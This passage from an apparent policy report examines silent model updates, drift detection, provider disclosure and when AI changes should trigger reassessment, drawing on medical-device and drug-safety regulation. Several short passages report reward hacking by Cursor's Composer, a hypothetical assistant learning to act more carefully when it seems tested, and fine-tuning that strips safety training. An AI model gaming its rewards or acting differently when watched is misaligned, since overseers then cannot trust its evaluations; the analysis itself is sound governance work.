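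The estimate of the halving comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons gave similar results. The researchers could not identify the cause and found no notice of a change. The weights may well have stayed the same. Anthropic reserves the right to change the software that serves the model, including routers and safety classifiers, and says this can cause minor differences. An assessor who measured only the effect of the verb would have found no change.

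The evidence for another reported case is much weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The snapshot strongly influenced the agents' preferences in eight runs in May 2026 and had no effect in eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment could also produce an effect of exactly zero in every June run, and eight runs under one set-up can't rule that out.

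### Detecting changes from outside

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to look for such changes. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, and recorded these logarithms for the first token of each reply.

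Because the values vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers compared averages over two successive sets of 24 requests:

*S* = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *k* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later sets. The researchers counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1 means that token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The count therefore excludes small changes, although the method could detect a single step of further training in laboratory tests.

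Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or almost one per monitored endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which deployers might expect to be stable because the weights are public. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

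At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods the researchers tested. A regulator could afford to watch thousands of endpoints. But the test detects only that something changed. The cause might be new weights, new hardware or a harmless adjustment to how the system splits text into tokens, and someone would still have to find out whether the replies had become worse. The test also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to AI models, returned them.

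### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what companies disclose. It covers nine providers that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that serve models from several developers. They asked 29 questions about each provider, on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice before a model is retired, and whether safety evaluations identify the version tested. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and used archived web pages to see what companies had said earlier.

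The providers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44 percent. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere did slightly better than OpenAI as a percentage, at 62.9 against 62.2, because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
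| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that identify safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

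Most providers publish substantial safety evidence, but nobody outside can connect it to the model that answers a request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not state whether they came from the version dated 7 August 2025 that the API offers. Anthropic comes closest, because it names a fixed version and says that it evaluated the final release. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

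The alias deepseek-chat covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so a careful developer could have followed the changes. But a test report that gave only the alias would not identify which model was tested.

Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal obstacles. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. Five other providers prohibit building competing products, and those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or re-evaluation.

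One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. This matters most for close rankings and for judgements such as whether a clause discourages benchmarking. The paper is also inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, giving both three and four. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples, but a zero means only that they found no public evidence, so a company with excellent internal records could still score zero.

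Two hosts show that providers could disclose more. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes whenever they change. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model, which the other six hosts do not. Both companies do this commercially, so the lack of similar disclosure elsewhere is largely a choice.

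Even with a hash, the customer has to trust the host to run the files that match it. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove which model produced a reply, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such proof takes several minutes for a fairly small model. An inspector with access to a company's servers could compare hashes directly, without the company having to publish its weights.

### Systems that keep learning

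Most providers train a model, fix its weights and then release it. With continual learning, the weights keep changing after release in response to new information, including what users do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes this from memory and retrieval, which give a model information without changing its weights. A provider can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but there is no reliable way to remove harmful behavior the model has learned in its weights.

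The essay describes CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that learns from which suggestions users accept. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, many of them truthfully. If CodeBot learns that complying satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even if no one attacks it. It may also learn how to exploit software flaws from legitimate discussions, or learn to be more careful when a conversation resembles a test. Because the same weights hold CodeBot's skills and its safety training, new learning can also overwrite some of that training.

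An evaluation of a system that changes after release gradually loses validity. If a company releases a new version every five hours, and each one raises the share of sycophantic replies by 0.05 percentage points, a rate that began at 5 percent will reach 12.2 percent after 30 days and 144 versions. The company would need about 3 million test replies from each version to reliably detect the difference between one version and the next, but only about 230 from each to detect the difference between the first and the last. It therefore needs to keep the first version as a fixed reference for later comparisons.

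In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described training its coding model Composer on real users' interactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science's course on the method, the company turns users' responses into reward signals, trains the model on them and releases the updated model. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models.

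According to a summary on daily.dev, a developer news site, Cursor's post reports that users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to exploit the reward signals. It sometimes avoided a bad score by making faulty requests to its tools, or put off making an edit by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed these behaviors, which affect how well the product works. If the model became more flattering instead, as GPT-4o did, users' ratings might improve and hide the problem.

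Composer is the clearest example of a released product that learns almost continuously, but it still changes in separate versions that its maker can test and number. GPT-5's router in ChatGPT also learns from use, but it only chooses which model answers. As far as their makers have disclosed, the leading general chatbots in late 2026 do not change their weights during conversations.

Researchers are working on systems that would keep learning after release, which changes their weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, because every benchmark, safety review and external approval applies to one set of weights. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies assistants that absorb facts from the people they serve, who may be mistaken or lying. Its learning method reduced the model's retention of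 unrelated facts by 3 to 4 percentage points. The study recommends retrieval for facts that change often or that someone may need to trace or remove. Under that advice, a benefits office would keep its rules in a document library, even if it could train them into the model.

### When the model behind an assessment changes

The benefits office's test found five wrongly discouraging answers in 1,000 past cases, which implies about 200 a year among its claimants. Suppose the vendor requests the model through an alias, and the AI company replaces the model with one that makes this mistake twice as often. About 400 claimants a year will then receive such an answer, but the office's assessment will still give the old figure.

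Repeating the test would help the office less than it might expect, because reliably detecting a doubling from 0.5 to 1 percent would take about 4,700 cases for each version. The office could learn more from its 1,000 cases by comparing the two versions' answers case by case, but some would differ even if the model had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8 or 7 percent of the time when asked again. At those rates, 28 to 70 of the office's 1,000 answers would change by chance. The office should therefore run the original version twice to learn how much its answers normally vary.

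The caseworkers' knowledge can go out of date too. A caseworker who has used the adviser for a year may know that it is too strict with self-employed claimants and correct for that. If an update removes the fault, the correction causes new errors. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines the underlying problem, in which even expert users can't explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input. A silent update makes this likely, but an announced one can also cause it if the provider kept no usable record of what changed, or put the explanation in a technical document that caseworkers never see or have no time to read.

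Caseworkers would soon ignore the notices if every change were announced. Ferrario and Hatherley propose instead telling each group of users about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. A caseworker might need one sentence about self-employed claimants, while the person responsible for the assessment would need the version number and the test results.

The office can also ask its vendor to use a fixed version of the model. Anthropic advises organisations that run Claude Code through other companies' cloud services to do this, because the aliases move to the latest model. A fixed version gives the office time to test a replacement before claimants use it, but it also delays any improvements. The Sonnet 4.6 results suggest that the office should still repeat a few standard questions regularly, even with a fixed version. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests for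 it fail, so the office has to finish testing a replacement before that date or take the adviser out of service.

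## Deciding which changes need a new assessment

Some providers release new versions every few hours, too often to repeat a full impact assessment each time. But if a provider never repeats the assessment, the assessment soon describes a system that nobody uses. Someone has to decide which changes need a new assessment, which need only a note in the records, and which need nothing. Medical device regulators have gone furthest in working this out. They let companies agree on certain changes with them in advance.

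### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022 the law has offered an alternative. The company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the company can make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

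- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the company expects afterwards. It also covers how often the device will change, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every copy will change in the same way. A hospital's copy may adapt to that hospital's patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify it.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company has to fix the pass mark in advance. The protocol also covers how the company will inform users, watch for problems and, where possible, restore an earlier version.
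- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

In a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff said that the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the device before any changes. It should also consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if the company makes all of them. This assessment is narrower than a human rights impact assessment because it covers only whether the device remains safe and effective.

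A plan may not change the device's intended use or, in most cases, its indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for). The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test, so a plan to "improve the model as new data arrive" would probably be too vague. If the company makes a listed change without following the protocol, it will probably need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

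One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original software detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. It has to show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the detection rate, allowing for sampling error, is still above 88 percent. If the software passes, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, documents the change in its own records and releases the new version.

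The manufacturer measures the permitted loss against the original device, however many times it retrains the model. Suppose three rounds of retraining bring the detection rate to 89.2, then 88.5, then 87.9 percent. No round lowers the rate by more than a point, but the third version fails because its total loss exceeds the limit.

In a variation on the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. That could help patients, but the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation before marketing the software for that purpose.

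Real plans may judge an update against more than one baseline. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI device that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The updated version had to meet the overall accuracy targets set for the original, but the manufacturer compared its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version. If later updates followed the same rule, accuracy for one subgroup could fall slightly with each update while overall accuracy stayed on target.

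Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. But some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices at all. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had any reported update with new data. It attributes this scarcity partly to the cost and delay of re-approval, which a plan is meant to avoid.

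Outsiders can learn only part of what the plans contain. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90 percent of the 43 plans, but an impact assessment for only 72 percent. For the other 28 percent, a doctor or patient could not find out whether the manufacturer had considered the risks of its changes. The FDA also does not intend to review changes again when a company makes them under its plan, so much depends on the company's own quality controls.

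### The AI Airlock workshop

British law does not yet provide for such plans, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, supports them. The agency uses its AI Airlock programme to explore how rules might work for real AI products. On 11 February 2026 it brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers to discuss changes to three products. One uses a large language model to summarise patients' records, another helps pharmacies assess suspicious skin lesions, and the third analyses retinal scans for rare inherited diseases.

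The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records expert opinion and is not the agency's policy. The workshop, which the agency calls a simulation, was a structured discussion in which nobody altered a live product or measured the effect on patients.

Participants tried out a draft flowchart for identifying a "significant change", one that needs regulatory reassessment. They found that the size of a technical change was a poor guide to its significance. A shifted decimal point on a screen could mislead a clinician, whereas retraining on more data from patients the company has already tested might make little difference. They expected reassessment if a product for adults were extended to children, or if the public began to use a tool designed for professionals. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects the company cannot monitor.

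For the record summariser, most thought that a plan could cover small changes to the instructions, within limits set in advance. Switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside the plan. By that standard, a hospital that accesses its model through an alias could need a new assessment even if it had changed nothing itself.

The safeguards around a product can also weaken while the product stays the same. Clinicians may check the summariser's output less carefully as they grow used to it. The participants suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback from clinicians, though either could happen for harmless reasons. They also proposed treating a decline in human oversight as a separate kind of change.

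Participants strongly agreed that companies should track the combined effect of small updates and state in advance what total would require reassessment, but they did not settle what that total should be. They also saw a difficulty with fixed tests. The retinal tool may cover more genes over time, so the original test cases will represent its work less well, but replacing them removes the common point of comparison. The company could still compare versions by running both on the new cases, provided it had kept the old version working.

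### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the intended purpose counts too. The Act exempts changes that the provider of a learning system determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

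The two regimes also differ in who checks the plan. The FDA must authorise each plan, whereas under the AI Act the providers of most systems in the Annex III areas assess their own conformity. The vendor of the hypothetical benefits adviser could therefore both write the list of planned changes and decide whether an update was on it.

Even an unplanned update might not require a new assessment. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a new model doubles the adviser's rate of wrongly discouraging answers to 1 percent. If the vendor promised in its documents that at least 98 percent of answers would be correct, it could argue that the system still complies. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes the Act permits without a new assessment can still change how much people should rely on a system.

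AI agents can adjust their behaviour as they work, which makes it harder to tell expected adaptation from substantial modification. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *AI Agents Under EU Law* and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. No regulator has yet had to decide such a case, because the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

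### Triggers for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power as a rough measure of how much a model has changed. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, which is more than most companies could afford.

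Computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects people. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The guideline also misses most changes outside the model, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, because rewriting instructions or loosening a filter involves no training. Nor does it specify when the original developer should reassess its own model. Under the guidelines, further training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses.

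The original developer's duties are clearer in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their case for considering the risks acceptable. Giving the model more tools or more computing power for its answers could be such a change, even if its weights stay the same. The Code also calls for an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions.

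Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify the main weakness: the company judges whether a change is material. A company could treat each small gain in capability as immaterial, and the AI Office would depend on the company's own reports to find out.

California leaves even more of the definition to companies. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. Outsiders can criticise a published definition that is too lax, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the definition.

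Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily throughout February. By March its capabilities may have changed considerably, even though no single adjustment met the company's definition. They are writing about systems that companies use internally, for which both laws require quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. A released chatbot could change in the same way.

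Neither approach is designed for diffuse harm. The Code concentrates on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also covers harmful manipulation of large populations. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. That definition would not cover an update that made 100 million people slightly lonelier, because the harm would not be a single incident.

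### TikTok Lite and the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, whether a change needs a new assessment depends on how it may affect people. The largest platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to mental and physical well-being.

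In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks before the launch, especially the risk of addiction among children. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and warned that it might order TikTok to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

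The Commission closed the case without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law. Still, the case shows that a regulator can use a duty to reassess to act on diffuse and cumulative harm. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted, because the missing assessment was itself a possible breach.

It helped that the feature was new and easy to see, with a name and a launch date. If TikTok had adjusted its recommendation algorithm in 20 small steps, each keeping people watching slightly longer, the company could have argued that none was critical, and outsiders might not have noticed. The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated, usually because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with a smaller chatbot could introduce the same kind of rewards without being subject to this duty.

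### How small changes add up

Whether a series of small changes triggers a new assessment depends largely on which earlier version a company compares them with. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test, and a drop of 2 percentage points or more requires a new assessment. The company then releases ten updates, each of which lowers the refusal rate by 0.5 points. If the company compares each version with the one before, it finds a drop of only 0.5 points each time and never has to reassess. Yet the refusal rate has fallen by 5 points, to 90 percent, and the chatbot now complies with twice as many harmful requests as at the start.

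If the company compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the drop reaches 2 points at the fourth update and triggers a review.

The review may not stop the decline. If the reviewers accept the fourth version, with a refusal rate of 93 percent, it becomes the new reference. The next review comes at the eighth update, when the rate is 91 percent. Reviewers who look only at the change since the last assessment could approve a 2-point loss every time. A fixed minimum refusal rate would prevent this. If the minimum were 92 percent, the company could not release the seventh update, whatever earlier reviewers had accepted.

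US device law has a partial safeguard of this kind. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change control plan must use the version from before any changes under the plan. It can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a separate application.

Small drops are also hard to detect, so a company that compares only neighbouring versions with a small test may honestly conclude ten times in a row that nothing has changed.

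Even with the right baseline, a single average can hide worse performance in one area. An update might make the chatbot refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks and fewer requests for advice on self-harm, leaving the overall refusal rate at 95 percent. González and colleagues found that neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act clearly defines better or worse performance. They recommend that manufacturers decide before approval what to do when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.

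### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard showed how little providers disclose about updates, want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty:

- A *capability trigger* applies if an update moves benchmark results beyond a set limit, significantly changes what the system refuses in a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous capability it did not have before. The provider must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
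- A *drift trigger* applies if the system's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set limit, even if nobody knows whether they have become worse. The provider must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies if the provider changes a part outside the model, such as the system instructions, filters, retrieval, routing or tools. The provider must disclose the change in a log within a fixed time.

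In the benefits office, a new way of searching the rule library would go into the log. If the AI company replaced the model and the adviser's answers changed noticeably, the office would have to update the documentation too. If the adviser also began to help people forge documents, which it had refused to do before, it would need a full new evaluation.

The log is the most original part of the proposal, because it includes changes that the compute guideline does not cover, whether or not the provider considers them important. But the listed components do not include the model's weights, so a provider that retrained its model would have a duty to act only if the tests detected a large enough difference.

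Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and say that someone still has to choose which behaviours matter. Their proposal does not specify which earlier version to compare with, so a careless regulator could reproduce the problem of the ten small updates. It also suits hosted systems better than open-weight models, which other people can change without the original developer knowing.

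### Cost, gaming and diffuse harm

Most of these rules did not apply to ChatGPT in April 2025, but that month's GPT-4o update is a useful test of how they would work:

| Rule | Would it have required a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| Substantial modification under the AI Act | Only if ChatGPT was high-risk and the update affected its compliance or intended purpose |
| One third of training compute | No, because OpenAI was updating its own model |
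| EU Code of Practice | Only if OpenAI thought the update undermined its case that systemic risks were acceptable |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the update met OpenAI's own definition of a substantial modification |
| Digital Services Act | Only if ChatGPT was a designated service and the update counted as a feature with a critical impact |
| A plan like those for medical devices | Probably, unless the plan listed a new reward signal based on users' ratings |
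| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Only if the capability or safety tests covered sycophancy, though the drift trigger might have required new documentation |

The device-style plan does best here, but it would also have required new authorisation for helpful changes that OpenAI had not foreseen, possibly including the October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Waiting for reviewers can also delay changes. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European bodies that certify medical devices were offering audits within a year, according to figures that González and colleagues cite.

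Abraham and Bucknall's approach would cost less because only the capability trigger leads to a full evaluation. A provider can log a new system instruction in minutes, and could do so after an emergency fix such as the one OpenAI made on the Sunday night. Running a large set of prompts on each version costs more, but a provider can automate it. Small companies, which may have no evaluation staff, would find the expense harder to bear. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the added cost and the loss of flexibility.

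Companies can game nearly any threshold. They can divide a large change into small ones, use just under a third of the original computing power for a modification, or describe the intended purpose so broadly that nothing falls outside it. They can also train a model to do well on the tests that regulators use, while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Secret tests would also prevent a company from checking in advance whether its update will pass. The component trigger is harder to game, since a provider has either changed a filter or it hasn't. An outsider would still need access to the provider's records to find a change missing from the log.

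Diffuse harm is the hardest to catch, partly because most thresholds don't account for how many people a system reaches. The doubling in the benefits adviser's rate of wrongly discouraging answers is a rise of only half a percentage point, far below a 2-point limit. Across 100 offices, though, it would affect about 20,000 more people a year.

A regulator could instead set the limit as a number of people, for example by requiring a new assessment if an update would wrongly discourage more than 100 extra claimants a year. For a single office with 40,000 claimants, that would be an increase of 0.25 percentage points. For 100 offices with 4 million claimants in total, it would be 0.0025 points. Detecting so small an increase would take about 125 million test cases for each version, which no test before release could include. The limit would still catch the doubling, which a much smaller test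 can detect, but across 100 offices it would not catch increases just above 100 people.

Tests of the system's answers also can't show what happens to people later. The FDA's guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that manufacturers plan how to track misdiagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. Official reports may not provide the missing information. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture a gradual decline in an AI device's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

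Some harm grows without any change to the product. If a chatbot's users double in number, or begin to rely on it for advice about their marriages, a reassessment trigger tied to updates would not apply. AI Airlock participants thought a change control plan should not cover such shifts, and companies should look for them through monitoring after release. Fixed dates for reassessment, such as the Digital Services Act's yearly review, also help, but reviewers will need evidence of how people have been using the product and what has happened to them.

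## Collecting evidence of harm after release

A company that reassesses a product on a fixed date needs evidence of what has happened to people since the last assessment. Drug regulators have collected such evidence for decades, largely from individual reports by patients and doctors. These reports are good at revealing rare and unusual injuries but poor at revealing a small rise in a common problem, which is the form much of the diffuse harm from AI would take.

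### How drug safety reporting works

In the United States, patients and health professionals can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the drug's manufacturer, but don't have to. Manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, the most urgent within 15 days, as an FDA official explains in De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. Until recently, the FDA handled about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it began merging them into one system that publishes reports as they arrive.

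Staff code each report with terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that a computer can count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" together. It has several levels, from very specific terms up to whole organ systems. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), screening at the second most specific level works well.

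The computer then looks for a signal, a possible link between a drug and a reaction that deserves investigation. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed with British data. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the same share for other drugs:

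PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the reaction, and *b* is the number that don't. The numbers *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison drugs.

Evans and colleagues required a signal to have at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which chance alone would reach in about 1 in 20 comparisons. They applied these criteria to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 percent were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13 percent were probably due to the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17 percent, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. Lower thresholds would have caught more real reactions but also given reviewers more false alarms.

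The FDA lists new signals every quarter in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. A signal only starts an inquiry, so a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency believes the drug caused the problem. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may take no action, ask for more data, change the label, require a special safety programme, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

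### What a reporting ratio can and cannot show

Suppose a regulator collects reports about a chatbot. It has 2,000 reports on the new version, of which 40 mention dependence, and 10,000 reports on older versions, of which 50 do. The ratio is:

(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 10,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4

The chi-squared statistic is about 50, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.6 to 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The regulator has good reason to read the 40 reports closely and ask the company what it changed.

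But the calculation contains no count of users, so the ratio does not mean that users of the new version are four times as likely to become dependent. Suppose the new version had 80 percent as many users as the older ones, over the same length of time. At the old rate, the regulator would expect exactly 40 reports of dependence. The ratio could still be 4 if the company had fixed other faults, so that people sent far fewer complaints about everything else.

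Publicity can also raise the ratio. If 20 of the 40 people reported their dependence only because they had read a news story about it, the ratio without them would be about 2. Duplicate reports have the same effect, for example when a user and a parent both report one case.

Other errors make harm look smaller than it is. If the older versions also made people dependent, comparing the new version with them understates the problem, so the regulator should also compare it with other companies' chatbots. Most people who are harmed never report it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

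A regulator of chatbots would also lack a shared dictionary for classifying harms, such as the one drug regulators have in MedDRA. AI has several competing lists instead. If staff filed half of the 40 reports under "compulsive use", the ratio for dependence would fall to 2. Balendran's *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* lists standard terms among five practices that medical AI could borrow from drug safety.

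Users also seldom know which version they are using, so the regulator could calculate the ratio only if the company attached a version number to each report. Without version numbers, the regulator could still track the total number of reports over time, which the European Medicines Agency suggests doing to catch manufacturing faults and new kinds of misuse. For a chatbot, a sudden rise in complaints might be a sign of an unannounced update.

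### Vioxx and the problem of common illnesses

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That day, Merck's head of research told analysts that the worldwide reporting system had turned up nothing of concern, according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004). Steven Galson of the FDA said that when an illness is as common as heart disease, picking out the cases caused by a drug is "almost impossible".

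The evidence that led to the withdrawal came from a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Researchers randomly gave 2,587 patients either Vioxx or a placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, reports that 59 people in the Vioxx group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 34 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so Vioxx probably accounted for about 25 of the 59 cases, but nobody could tell which 25, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would have seen about 2.3 cases on average, compared with 1.3 without the drug, which is too small a difference for any doctor to notice.

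The choice of comparison group mattered too. A trial submitted to the FDA in 2000 had found heart attacks in 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on another painkiller, naproxen. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The placebo trial ruled this out as the whole explanation, because it did not compare Vioxx with naproxen.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what regulators could have seen about Vioxx at the time. In the World Health Organization's database of individual reports, the link between Vioxx and heart attacks crossed the usual threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. About 93 percent of these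 heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk had become public. The signal was strongest in 2006 and 2008, when nobody was taking the drug.

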